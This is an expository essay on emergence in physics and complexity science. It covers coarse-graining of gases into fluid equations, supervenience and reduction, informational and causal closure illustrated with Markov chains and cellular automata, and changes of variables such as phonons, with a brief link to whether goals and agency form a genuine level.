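# Emergence through coarse-graining: when a higher level of description is genuinely new, and what this says about agency and intelligence

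## Microscopic states, coarse descriptions and levels

Emergence is the appearance, in a system of many parts, of properties or behaviour that the parts do not have on their own. A lake has a temperature although no single water molecule does, and a person has beliefs although no single neuron does. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, and the word "emergent" in this sense comes from the English philosopher G. H. Lewes, who used it in 1875. *Emergent Properties* (O'Connor, 2020) describes emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. For example, a tornado depends at every moment on the air and dust inside it, but it would be the same tornado with different dust, and a meteorologist can understand it rather well without knowing any particle physics.

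Almost everyone in the debate accepts that higher levels depend on lower ones, but the autonomy of higher levels is disputed. Any system of many parts can be described more briefly by leaving out most of the detail. Some of these shorter descriptions seem to capture a new level of nature, while others are only summaries. Physicists, philosophers and complexity scientists disagree about what makes the difference. The same disagreement affects agency and intelligence, because "belief", "goal" and "plan" also belong to short descriptions of systems with many parts.

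### One gas, two descriptions

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, treat a theory as a set of possible states plus a rule that takes each state to the next. Two theories of this kind describe a box of gas.

In the detailed theory, the simplest model treats the molecules as hard spheres. A microstate is a complete specification of the parts at one moment, here the position and momentum of every sphere. The rule is Newton's. Each sphere moves in a straight line until it touches another, and then the two bounce. If ω is the direction of the line between their centres, the velocities after the bounce are

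vᵢ′ = vᵢ − ((vᵢ − vⱼ)·ω) ω  and  vⱼ′ = vⱼ + ((vᵢ − vⱼ)·ω) ω,

so the spheres exchange the part of their velocities that lies along that line, and total momentum and energy stay the same. A cubic millimetre of ordinary air holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. With six numbers for each, its microstate is a list of some 10¹⁷ numbers.

The coarser theory starts by dividing the box into small cells, each big enough to hold a great many molecules. For a cell of volume V with n molecules of mass m, the density, flow velocity and temperature are

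ρ = nm/V,  u = (1/n) Σ vⱼ,  T = (m/3k) · (1/n) Σ |vⱼ − u|²,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts energy into degrees. Pressure then follows from density and temperature. These quantities are macro variables, and their values in all the cells together make up the macrostate. Coarse-graining is the map from microstates to macrostates. It is many-to-one: exchange the velocities of two molecules in the same cell, and the microstate changes while density, flow and temperature stay as they were.

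Averages make good variables because they fluctuate little when there are many particles. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives the relative fluctuation of temperature as about 1/√N for N particles. This is ten per cent for a hundred molecules, so "the temperature" means little there, but it is below one part in a hundred million for the cubic millimetre of air.

Macrostates have a rule of their own, the Navier–Stokes equations. For a fluid that does not compress, in units that make its density 1, they read

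∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + μ∇²u,  ∇·u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side contains the push from differences in pressure p and the friction between neighbouring layers. The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as out of it. Molecules affect these equations only through the number μ, which measures viscosity.

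### Effective theories and where they stop

Fluid mechanics is an effective theory, meaning that it uses macro variables to predict well within a limited domain, without reference to the parts. Engineers and forecasters don't need the microstate to apply the Navier–Stokes equations to the air over a wing, the weather or blood in medical devices, uses that Kovac reports in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*

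The limits of the domain became much clearer in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof, with a version for the proof checker Lean, that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time. The solution breaks down there because the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, had proved in November that a singularity can form even when no outside force acts on the fluid.

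No real gas does this, because its molecules have a finite total energy. The equations rely on averages over small cells of gas, and these averages stop making sense once the flow changes sharply over the distance a molecule travels between collisions. Any cell small enough to have a single flow velocity then contains too few molecules to average over. The engineers and applied mathematicians who spoke to Kovac were unworried. They had always regarded the equations as an approximation with a "regime of validity", and the singular flow is too contrived to turn up in a wind tunnel. An effective theory can therefore work very well within its domain even if it gives absurd results outside it.

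Most coarse-grainings do not yield an effective theory. Suppose someone records only whether the number of molecules in the left half of the box is even or odd. This is a valid many-to-one map with two macrostates, but the parity changes whenever a molecule crosses the middle, so predicting it would require following every molecule near the line. Carroll and Parola make the same point with the Earth's orbit. One can predict the Earth's path around the Sun from the position and momentum of its centre of mass, but not from an arbitrary selection of facts about its atoms.

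For this reason, a "level" has to be more than a description with some detail missing. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, object that if it were not, dropping a few decimal places from a measurement would create a new level. They also reject the idea that a level is just a physical scale, such as metres or nanometres, because levels in many sciences do not line up in a single order from small to large. They find a hierarchy in which small things compose bigger ones inadequate too. An atom gets nearly all its interesting properties from the interactions among its constituents, which a list of those constituents leaves out. They instead tie levels to the explanatory questions that people can ask and answer.

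### Supervenience and reduction

Two relations between levels come up constantly in this literature, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Supervenience means that the higher level cannot differ unless the lower level also differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates it with a forger who copies an El Greco painting molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, so these supervene on the microphysical properties of the canvas. Its price and authorship can differ because they depend on facts outside the canvas. Similarly, two boxes of gas that match molecule for molecule must have the same temperature and flow, although boxes with the same temperature and flow can be in countless different molecular states.

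Any coarse-graining assigns exactly one macrostate to each microstate, so its macrostates automatically supervene on the microstates. This is true even of the useless even-or-odd variable. Supervenience also doesn't explain why two levels vary together. In metals, electrical and thermal conductivity rise and fall together by a law of nature, so each supervenes on the other, and neither is the "lower" level. The word "cannot" in the definition may mean that something is logically impossible or only that the laws of nature rule it out. Even a dualist, who takes the mind to be distinct from matter, can agree that the laws of nature rule out mental differences without physical ones.

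Reduction also requires a derivation of the higher-level theory from the lower-level one, with whatever linking assumptions the derivation needs. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert called for such a derivation of the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, supplied one for hard spheres in a box where a sphere that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side.

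Their route has an intermediate stop. They first replace the long list of positions and velocities by one function f(t, x, v), the density of molecules at place x with velocity v. To do this they let the number of spheres N grow and the diameter ε shrink while keeping α = Nε² constant (in three dimensions), where α measures how often a molecule collides. In the limit, f obeys an equation that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann proposed in the nineteenth century,

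∂f/∂t + v·∇f = α Q(f, f).

The left side describes free flight, and Q accounts for the collisions that knock molecules into and out of each velocity. The hard part is showing that the molecules stay almost statistically independent, since every collision tends to correlate the two that meet. Oscar Lanford proved this in 1975, but only for very short times. Deng and colleagues extended the proof to any length of time over which Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution.

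Then they let α grow without limit. Collisions become so frequent that the velocities around each point settle into a bell curve,

f ≈ ρ/(2πT)^(3/2) · exp(−|v − u|²/2T),

in units where m and k equal 1. Density, flow and temperature fix this curve completely. All other information about the velocities drops out, and the remaining quantities obey the fluid equations. Depending on how the gas starts, the result is the Navier–Stokes system or the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

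The reduction depends on substantial linking assumptions. The gas must be so dilute that the spheres fill a vanishing share of the box, which excludes water, although engineers routinely apply the same equations to it. The fluid equations must have a smooth solution over the period in question, so the theorem applies only before any singularity. The theorem also requires α to stay far below √(log|log ε|), with ε in units of the box. For air in a box one metre wide, that expression is about 1.8, while α is around two million. The theorem therefore establishes the behaviour in an ideal limit and gives no error estimate for a real room.

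The theorem also assumes that the initial microstate is random, which does not follow from Newton's laws. This assumption matters because the motion of the spheres is reversible and the behaviour of a viscous fluid is not. If a gas were stirred and the velocity of every molecule were reversed after the swirl died away, the molecules would travel back along their paths and the swirl would return, contrary to the fluid equations. The theorem allows for such exceptions because it shows that the equations hold with a probability approaching one for a random initial microstate, and the reversed gas is in an extremely special microstate.

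Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of science reduces in this way. Ernest Nagel's mid-twentieth-century account of reduction framed the debate, and many of his successors hold that higher-level phenomena in physics are reducible "in principle". Robertson and Wilson contrast them with Nancy Cartwright and John Dupré, who argue that there is no evidence for so general a claim. The gas example offers some support for each side, because the derivation exists but came 125 years after Hilbert asked for it and covers idealised molecules in an idealised limit.

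Fluid mechanics is as useful as it was before the derivation, even though the fluid level supervenes on the molecules and, for a dilute gas, reduces to them. Engineers don't design wings by tracking spheres, and the derivation helps explain why they don't need to, because it identifies the conditions under which only a few averages matter.

### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion about emergence comes from running three questions together.

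Whether a workable coarser description exists is a question for mathematics and experiment. Rizi treats coarse-graining as lossy compression, like shrinking a photograph, and asks whether a finite set of macro variables can describe the phenomena within a given tolerance, and which map does so with the least distortion. For the gas, such a set exists within the domain described above.

A higher-level description that works might still be only shorthand for the detailed one, so we also have to ask whether it is new, and in what sense. Surprise is a poor test because it varies from person to person. Carroll and Parola try to replace it with objective properties of the map between the two theories.

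Carroll and Parola, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns", think the structures in a coarse description deserve the word "real" if the description still predicts well after nearly all the information about the system is discarded. Discarding information usually ruins prediction, so when it doesn't, that is a substantial fact about the system. Robertson and Wilson are more cautious and deliberately leave open whether such structures are real. They report a warning from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta against assuming that levels in a scientist's models are also levels in the world.

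Whether a description works and whether what it describes exists are separate questions. The Navier–Stokes equations work, but the perfectly continuous substance they describe does not exist. The number of molecules in the left half of the box really is even or odd, but no one would call that a level.

There are five main answers to the question of when a level is new. One is closure, which means that the level's variables are enough to predict their own future, so that also knowing the microstate would not improve the prediction. Another is that a change of variables makes available explanations that the original variables obscured. Many physicists instead look for a reorganisation of the parts, as when the atoms of a cooling magnet line up and the whole magnet acquires a direction that the underlying laws do not favour. Under a more recent proposal, a level is new if causal relations among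 its macrostates are stronger than those among the microstates. Under the strictest answer, a level is new only if nobody could derive it from below even in principle, which is strong emergence. The other four answers are compatible with derivation, and so with weak emergence.

Which of these is right matters a great deal for agency and intelligence. Explaining a chess move by the player's wish to save a queen uses a coarse description that leaves out neurons. Carroll and Parola note that a mental state may correspond to the condition of all the neurons together rather than to any local group of them. Dualists and materialists both accept some form of supervenience here, so it cannot be used to decide whether an animal or a computer program is an agent, but a criterion for newness might help. If goals form a new level in one of the five senses, researchers can check whether a given system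 meets the criterion, and someone who attributes goals to it can turn out to be wrong. Otherwise, "it wants to win" is just a convenient summary that speakers can use or drop as they like. The criteria may also give different results for the same system, since a program's goals could predict its behaviour very well and still be derivable from its code.

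## Levels whose variables predict their own future

Closure, the first of the five answers, requires a level's variables to predict their own future, as the variables of fluid mechanics do within its domain. The idea comes partly from a debate among philosophers about whether beliefs exist.

### Dennett's patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that may lie in empty space, as it does for a ring. Dennett contrasted it with the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost. Both points are well defined, but only the centre of gravity helps calculate how things move, which is a reason to take it seriously.

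Dennett made this more precise with pictures of 900 dots. A program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which formed five black bars, and then added random noise. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than this, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Naming one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so "five bars, with these exceptions" is a short message when few dots have the wrong colour. If a quarter of them do, listing the exceptions one by one takes more than 900 bits, but an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits in total. If half of them do, even that code saves nothing, and the pattern no longer exists.

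A still picture has no future to predict, so Dennett turned to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears after four ticks one square further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows a glider's position and direction can predict where it will be a hundred ticks later without calculating the state of each cell, as long as stray debris doesn't destroy it first.

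### The commuting diagram

Carroll and Parola turn this kind of prediction into a condition on theories. Let E_micro be the rule that takes each microstate to the next, E_macro the rule for macrostates, and Φ the coarse-graining. The coarse theory emerges from the detailed one if

Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a))

for every microstate a in the theory's domain. Mathematicians draw this as a square with two routes from one corner to the opposite one, and they say that the diagram commutes when both routes end in the same place. For a gas, one route lets the molecules collide for a second and then takes averages. The other takes the averages first and runs the fluid equations for a second.

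A suitable E_macro exists only if microstates that share a macrostate now will also share one at the next step. Whether the number of molecules in half a box is even or odd fails this condition, because two microstates that both have an even count now can have one even and one odd count a moment later. Carroll and Parola also require Φ to stay the same over time. Otherwise, anyone could redefine the macrostates after each step to fit what had happened, and every system would have as many levels as one liked.

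They then sort the cases by what happens to the parts. Featureless emergence requires only the diagram, and their example is how classical mechanics arises from quantum mechanics. The quantum state of several particles is one wave function, which generally does not split into a piece for each particle. When it does split and each piece stays narrow, the average positions and momenta approximately obey Newton's laws. Many wave functions share the same averages, so the map is many-to-one, but it doesn't group small parts into larger ones.

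In local emergence, each macroscopic part consists of a particular neighbourhood of microscopic parts. Examples include the cells of a fluid and the blocks of neighbouring atoms whose average magnetisation physicists use to describe a magnet at large scales. Carroll and Parola distinguish simple local maps between the two levels from incompressible ones, which only a long list can specify. In nonlocal emergence, a macroscopic part need not correspond to any such neighbourhood. A treaty may belong in a good theory of international relations although no particular collection of people or objects makes it up. Similarly, the jolt that a passenger feels in a car depends on the driver and the road as well as on the passenger.

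All three types are weak emergence, since anyone with the microstate, the micro rule and the map Φ could compute the macroscopic future. Carroll and Parola leave open when such maps exist and how to measure their quality.

### A chain with four states

A small example shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose a system has four microstates and moves between them at random, with these probabilities at each step:

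| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

This is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. Because the chain is random, the two routes around the diagram must give the same probabilities. They do if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each group.

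Group A contains states 1 and 2, and group B contains states 3 and 4. State 1 moves to state 3 with probability 0.2 and never directly to state 4, while state 2 moves to state 4 with probability 0.2 and never directly to state 3, so both move to B with probability 0.2. State 3 moves to state 1 with probability 0.1 and to state 2 with probability 0.2, while state 4 moves to state 1 with probability 0.3 and never directly to state 2, so both move to A with probability 0.3. The groups therefore form an exact two-state chain that switches from A to B with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.3. The differences between states in the same group affect which state comes next but not the probability of switching groups, so the group screens off the state.

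Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 fails. State 1 stays in its group with probability 0.9 and state 3 with probability 0.7, so no single probability of staying describes the group. The coarse process also has a memory that the original chain lacks. In the long run, a system that has just entered the group of 1 and 3 stays for another step with probability 0.86, because it is probably in state 1. If it was already there a step earlier, the probability is 0.81. An observer who sees only the groups has to keep a record of the past to predict well, and even with a complete record would predict less well than one who knows the current state.

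Only three of the fifteen ways to group four states are closed in this sense: the pairing into A and B, the grouping that keeps all four separate, and the one that puts all four together.

### Closure in bits

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) restates the condition with information theory. When a computer runs a program that computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on what individual electrons are doing. Rosas and colleagues ask when natural systems have levels with the same independence, which they define in three ways.

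Informational closure concerns prediction. Let X be the microscopic process and Z the macroscopic one, and write I(past; future) for the mutual information, the number of bits that knowledge of the past supplies about the future on average. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

over every span of time. In the four-state chain, knowing the group A or B supplies 0.19 bits about the next group, and knowing the exact state supplies no more. For the failed grouping, the present group supplies 0.14 bits and the exact state 0.18.

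Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth had made the same condition the centre of their theory of emergence, published in 2023, under the name dynamical independence. It is equivalent to

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0,

where the bar means "given": once someone knows the macroscopic past, the microscopic past adds nothing. *Software in the natural world* builds directly on their work. The approach has an older relative in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), which suggests searching for macro variables by minimising the Granger causality from the micro variables to them. Granger causality measures how much one variable's past improves forecasts of another beyond what the second variable's own past already allows. As of early 2024, according to *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024), researchers had applied dynamical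 independence only to linear systems.

Causal closure is defined by comparing two ways of sorting pasts. The first puts two pasts of the microscopic process X in the same class if they give the same probabilities for the future of the macroscopic process Z. These classes capture every microscopic distinction that affects Z's future. The second sorts the pasts of Z by the same rule, using only macroscopic information. Z is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one. Anyone who wants to steer Z then needs to set only macroscopic variables. This guarantee depends on X including everything relevant. If X leaves something out, the classes give good predictions but may not describe causes.

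Computational closure is a relation between the theories of the two levels. The theory of X consists of classes of pasts that imply the same thing about the future of X itself, together with the transitions between those classes. The theory of Z is defined in the same way, using the pasts and futures of Z. The macroscopic process Z is computationally closed if each class in its theory is a merger of classes in the theory of X. A scientist could then obtain the theory of Z by simplifying the theory of X.

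Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that either one implies computational closure if the macrostate depends only on the present microstate. Computational closure does not imply the other two, as a four-state chain shows. States 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. One group contains states 1 and 2, and the other contains 3 and 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the groups follow one another like tosses of a fair coin. The best theory of a fair coin has a single class, which can be formed by merging all the classes of the detailed theory, so the grouping is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed, because the exact state determines the next group, while the current and past groups don't help predict it.

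They then work through models whose rules are fully known:

- In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, n molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step the model picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. With z molecules in the first chamber, the count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These depend only on z, so the count is closed. For 40 molecules it replaces about a trillion microstates with 41 macrostates.
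- In a magnet where every atom interacts equally with every other, the total energy is closed. The assumption of equal interaction matters. If only neighbours interact, two arrangements with the same energy can differ in how many single changes would lower it.
- A walker wanders at random over a network of tightly knit communities. The walker's community is closed, and so is the size of that community, which gives two levels stacked above the individual nodes.
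- In a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, the connections between neurons encode stored patterns. The overlap between the present activity and each pattern determines every neuron's input, so the overlaps predict their own future.

They also cite earlier work on simulated refugee movements, where under certain conditions the number of people at each location is closed, so a simulation need not follow individuals. In the cellular automaton rule 150, the parity of the number of black cells never changes, so parity is perfectly closed, although the same variable was useless for a gas. Whether a quantity belongs to a level depends on the dynamics and can't be determined from the quantity's definition alone.

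These derivations are about models. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that large real systems are harder to analyze because the classes of pasts are difficult to estimate from data.

### Coarse versions of cellular automata

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically for closed descriptions of the 256 elementary cellular automata. In each of these, a row of black and white cells evolves in steps, and each cell's next colour depends on its own current colour and those of its two neighbours. These are about the simplest cellular automata, but some behave in very complicated ways.

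Israeli and Goldenfeld's method divides the row into blocks of N cells and runs the original rule for N steps, so that each block's new state depends only on its own old state and those of its two neighbours. It then tries maps from blocks to single coarse cells. A map succeeds if the new colour of each coarse cell depends only on the old colours of that cell and its two neighbours. They accepted no approximations. For blocks of up to four cells they checked every map to two colours, 65,534 of them at the largest size, and they used another search for maps to more colours.

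Rule 146 is a good example. A cell becomes black if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if the only black one is its left or right neighbour, and the resulting pattern looks random. We can group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all its cells are black. Under rule 146, three adjacent cells can be black at the next step only if five adjacent cells are black now. After three steps, therefore, a block is black only if it and both its neighbours were black before. This is rule 128, one of the simplest rules, in which black regions shrink steadily from their edges. Changing a few of the original cells can alter the fine detail without limit and still leave the coarse version unchanged.

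Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They found none for rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-swapped forms, which make up the other sixteen. They suspected that larger blocks would work for these too, but did not have the computing power to check. In the transitions they mapped among elementary rules, the coarse rule never looked more complex than the original.

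Some of the successes were undecidable systems, for which no algorithm can answer every question about the long-term future. Rule 110 is one, because it can imitate any computer. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it to rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step. Their method uses the fact that certain blocks of five cells can never arise from an earlier state. If one of these blocks counts as black and every other block as white, the coarse row is entirely white from the first step onward. They grant that this may look trivial. A somewhat better case is a 14-colour automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which can imitate every other cellular automaton. If the unspecified entries in its rule table are filled in a particular way, it has a four-colour coarse version in which nothing ever changes and which tracks three kinds of persistent structure.

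These results show that an undecidable system can be predictable at some level of description. They are weaker evidence that such systems have interesting levels, because in both cases almost nothing happens at the predictable level.

### The description with one macrostate

The most obvious objection to closure is that a description with only one macrostate satisfies it perfectly. If every microstate of the universe is grouped under "something is the case", that macrostate predicts its successor without error, and no microscopic detail could improve the prediction. Both sides of the equation for informational closure equal zero. The description that keeps every detail is also closed, so closure alone is not enough to make a description a level.

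In practice, too, Rosas and colleagues note that algorithms searching for approximately closed groupings can end up at trivial ones, so their designers have added procedures to avoid these. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to exclude the one-colour map by hand. Their results suggest that, with large enough blocks, almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version like the one that sends rule 110 to rule 0. If such versions count as successes, closure is nearly universal, and we learn little about any particular system by finding it.

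The natural reply is to also require that a level's present carry information about its future. A single macrostate carries zero bits, whereas the groups A and B carry 0.19. This requirement also rules out pure noise, which is closed because nothing predicts it, not even the microscopic past. Rosas and colleagues reach a similar result by comparing theories. The theory of pure noise has one class, like the theory of a constant, so they count both as trivial. They likewise count two identical copies of a process as one level.

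Some awkward cases still meet this criterion. The parity in rule 150 carries one full bit of information about its own future, but it never changes, so it barely counts as a level. Independent systems are a bigger problem. If we treat the Moon and a teapot as one system and discard the teapot, the remaining description is closed, for all practical purposes, and predicts a great deal, but the Moon is not a higher level of the pair. To exclude this case, we have to require that the macro variables combine information from many parts.

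Even when a variable pools many parts, those parts may not do anything together. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports that, on a related measure, the centre of mass of a large number of random walkers counts as emergent even when the walkers do not interact. The centre of mass performs a random walk of its own. Closure explains why we can ignore the individual walkers, but many people would expect emergence to involve some organisation among them. A review of the field, *Emergence* (2025), finds it unclear how the three closures relate to novelty. This doubt is fair, because the closures establish that a description is self-sufficient, but a further argument is needed to show that self-sufficiency is the kind of newness that matters.

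A stricter test could require more than a non-zero amount of predictive information. Rosas and colleagues mention an earlier proposal based on efficiency, the predictive information a description provides divided by the information needed to specify its present state. For the four-state chain, the full description provides 0.50 bits about the next state and takes 1.88 bits to specify, a ratio of 0.27. The groups A and B provide 0.19 bits and take 0.97 bits to specify, a ratio of 0.19. If a new level had to be more efficient than the one below, this grouping would not qualify, even though it is perfectly closed. Requiring only closure and some predictive information is therefore a weaker test than it may seem, and people who accept both requirements can still disagree about which levels are new.

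### Closure that is only approximate

Exact closure is rare. Most groupings of a Markov chain destroy the property that the present alone predicts the future, and a small change to one probability is enough to break a grouping that works. Suppose state 1 in the first chain moves to state 3 with probability 0.21 instead of 0.2, and stays put with probability 0.69. The states in A no longer have the same chance of moving to B, so the diagram does not commute. Yet the old two-state model's estimate of the chance of being in B is still off by less than 1.5 percentage points, however far ahead the prediction. A definition under which A and B formed a level before the change but not after it would be useless in science, because nobody knows probabilities exactly.

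Carroll and Parola therefore allow the diagram to commute approximately, either to within some margin of error or with some probability. Predictions for the altered chain show the first kind of failure, since they are always slightly wrong. The predicted path of a glider shows the second, since it is exactly right until debris arrives and can then fail completely. A single average number of bits does not distinguish these failures, and someone relying on a coarse description needs to know which kind to expect.

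The tolerance for lost information also needs a limit. In the failed grouping of states 1 and 3 against 2 and 4, knowing the exact state adds only about 0.04 bits to the prediction of the next group, so a tolerance of 0.05 bits would admit that grouping as a level. The loss looks more serious as a share of the available information, at nearly a quarter, but we would still have to decide how large a share is acceptable.

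In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next item in a stream of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both make money. Dennett thought there might be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong, since the better choice depends on how costly errors are and how much effort a prediction is worth. How much a description loses is still a fact about the system, and anyone who bet on a pattern that was not there would go broke. Closure can therefore rank descriptions by what they lose and retain, but some other criterion has to set the point at which a good summary becomes a level.

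## Changes of variables that allow new explanations

The philosophers of physics Eleanor Knox, Alexander Franklin and Katie Robertson have proposed a criterion for when a summary counts as a higher level of description. In their view, the variables must change in a way that allows explanations the old variables could not give. Leaving out detail is not enough, even if the summary predicts well.

Knox develops the objection about dropped decimal places in her chapter of *Levels of Explanation*, edited by Robertson and Wilson. An engineer explaining why passengers survive a car crash can round every mass to the nearest kilogram. The rounded masses screen off the exact ones, yet nobody would say that kilograms form a higher level than grams. A Lego car is a similar case, because its mass is the sum of the bricks' masses and the same law of motion applies to the car and the bricks.

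Knox then imagines a nineteenth-century philosopher who believes that Newton's mechanics applies at every scale. In such a world, one could describe molecules, billiard balls, planets or anything in between in terms of masses and forces, so every choice of scale would supply a level of description. In actual science, by contrast, the Navier–Stokes equations bear little resemblance to the mechanics of molecules and stop working at small scales. Knox wants a criterion that separates levels like this from those that come merely from choosing a scale.

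### Two masses and a glowing spring

Franklin and Knox (2018), in *Emergence without limits*, begin with two equal masses in a row between two walls. A spring of stiffness k ties each mass to its wall, and a spring of stiffness c joins the masses to each other. Let x₁ and x₂ be the distances of the left and right mass from their resting places, counted as positive to the right. With m = 1, k = 1 and c = 4, Newton's law gives

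d²x₁/dt² = −5x₁ + 4x₂  and  d²x₂/dt² = 4x₁ − 5x₂.

Each equation contains both variables, so neither can stand alone. The standard remedy is to replace x₁ and x₂ by their sum, S = x₁ + x₂, and their difference, D = x₁ − x₂. Adding the two equations gives one for S, and subtracting them gives one for D:

d²S/dt² = −S  and  d²D/dt² = −9D.

S and D oscillate independently, with frequencies 1 and 3. (In general the frequencies are √(k/m) and √((k + 2c)/m).) When only S oscillates, the masses move together and the middle spring keeps its length. When only D oscillates, they move in opposite directions.

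Suppose someone pulls the left mass one unit to the right, holds the other in place, and lets both go. Then S = cos t and D = cos 3t, so x₁ = (cos t + cos 3t)/2 and x₂ = (cos t − cos 3t)/2. Each mass's motion combines both frequencies.

Franklin and Knox now suppose that the middle spring glows only when compressed. It is compressed whenever D is positive, so it flashes three times for each slow swing of S. We need only D and its equation to explain the rhythm of the flashes. Giving both masses the same push changes S but not the flashes. In the old variables we need both x₁ and x₂, and each contains a slow rhythm that is irrelevant to the flashes and cancels only when we subtract one from the other.

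We can drop S and still explain the flashes only because we changed variables first. If we keep x₁ and discard x₂ instead, we can't predict even x₁. When the left mass is at x₁ = 1, its acceleration is −5 if the other mass is at 0 and −1 if the other mass is at 1. D and its velocity, by contrast, determine the whole future of D, so the description that keeps only D is closed. The change of variables itself loses no information, since x₁ = (S + D)/2 and x₂ = (S − D)/2.

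Franklin and Knox admit that the novelty here is weak. Anyone can see without adopting new variables that the compression of the middle spring is x₁ − x₂. In her later chapter, Knox denies that S and D form a new level, because they depend too sensitively on the positions of the two masses. The case for novelty therefore depends on larger systems.

### From springs to phonons

In a crystal, forces that act much like springs hold atoms in a regular lattice. A one-gram diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Each can move in three directions, which gives about 1.5 × 10²³ displacements in total.

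Physicists need several approximations to handle them. Electrons are much lighter and faster than nuclei, so physicists treat the two separately and follow only the nuclei. Next, they imagine a block of N identical cells, with m atoms in each, that repeats in every direction. This removes the edges of the crystal from the problem and leaves 3Nm displacements. Finally, in the harmonic approximation, they assume that the atoms move only a little compared with the distance between neighbours, so the energy depends only on squares and products of displacements, as it does for ideal springs.

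The result is a huge set of coupled equations, and the method that worked for two masses also separates these. Each new variable q combines the displacements of all the atoms in the block and describes one wave running through it, with a particular direction, wavelength and type of vibration. Every such variable obeys

d²q/dt² = −ω²q,

where ω is the frequency of that wave. There are 3Nm of these variables, exactly as many as there were displacements.

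Quantum mechanics makes the waves resemble particles. An oscillation of frequency ω can gain or lose energy only in steps of ħω, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and a phonon is one such step. Physicists can describe the crystal by listing how many phonons each wave contains. Photons, the particles of light, also carry energy ħω and obey the same statistics. Franklin and Knox put more weight on a deeper similarity, which is that physicists derive photons from the electromagnetic field by almost the same procedure they use to derive phonons from the lattice. Someone who accepts that particles emerge from quantum fields therefore has good reason to accept that phonons emerge from crystals.

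In the harmonic approximation phonons never affect one another. Restoring the small terms that it dropped lets them collide, so that two phonons can merge into one, for example. Collisions make it possible to explain how heat moves through the crystal, which is Franklin and Knox's main example of a behaviour that becomes simple in the new variables. In an electrical insulator such as diamond, phonons carry heat from the hot end to the cold end much as molecules carry it through a gas. The conductivity is roughly

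κ ≈ ⅓ C v ℓ,

where C is the heat capacity per unit volume, v the speed of the phonons and ℓ the average distance that a phonon travels between collisions. Defects in the lattice shorten ℓ, so a flawed crystal conducts heat less well.

One could translate this explanation back into the displacements of atoms, because each phonon variable is a weighted sum of those displacements. But the translation would mention a vast number of atoms, and nothing in it would suggest that it left anything out. Franklin and Knox therefore think the value of the explanation is "invisible" to someone who works only with displacements.

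Franklin and Knox also distinguish phonons from phonon variables. The variables are combinations of displacements, so one can write them down at any temperature. But as a crystal gets hotter, the waves interact more strongly, until they can no longer be distinguished even approximately. The phonons have then disappeared, although the variables still exist. A mathematically valid change of variables is therefore not sufficient for emergence. They also require robustness, which means that the phenomenon survives ordinary disturbances and small changes of temperature. It doesn't have to occur in many kinds of material, so they would count phonons as emergent even if only aluminium had them. Their derivation doesn't let any quantity go to infinity, a step that many accounts of emergence in physics treat as essential.

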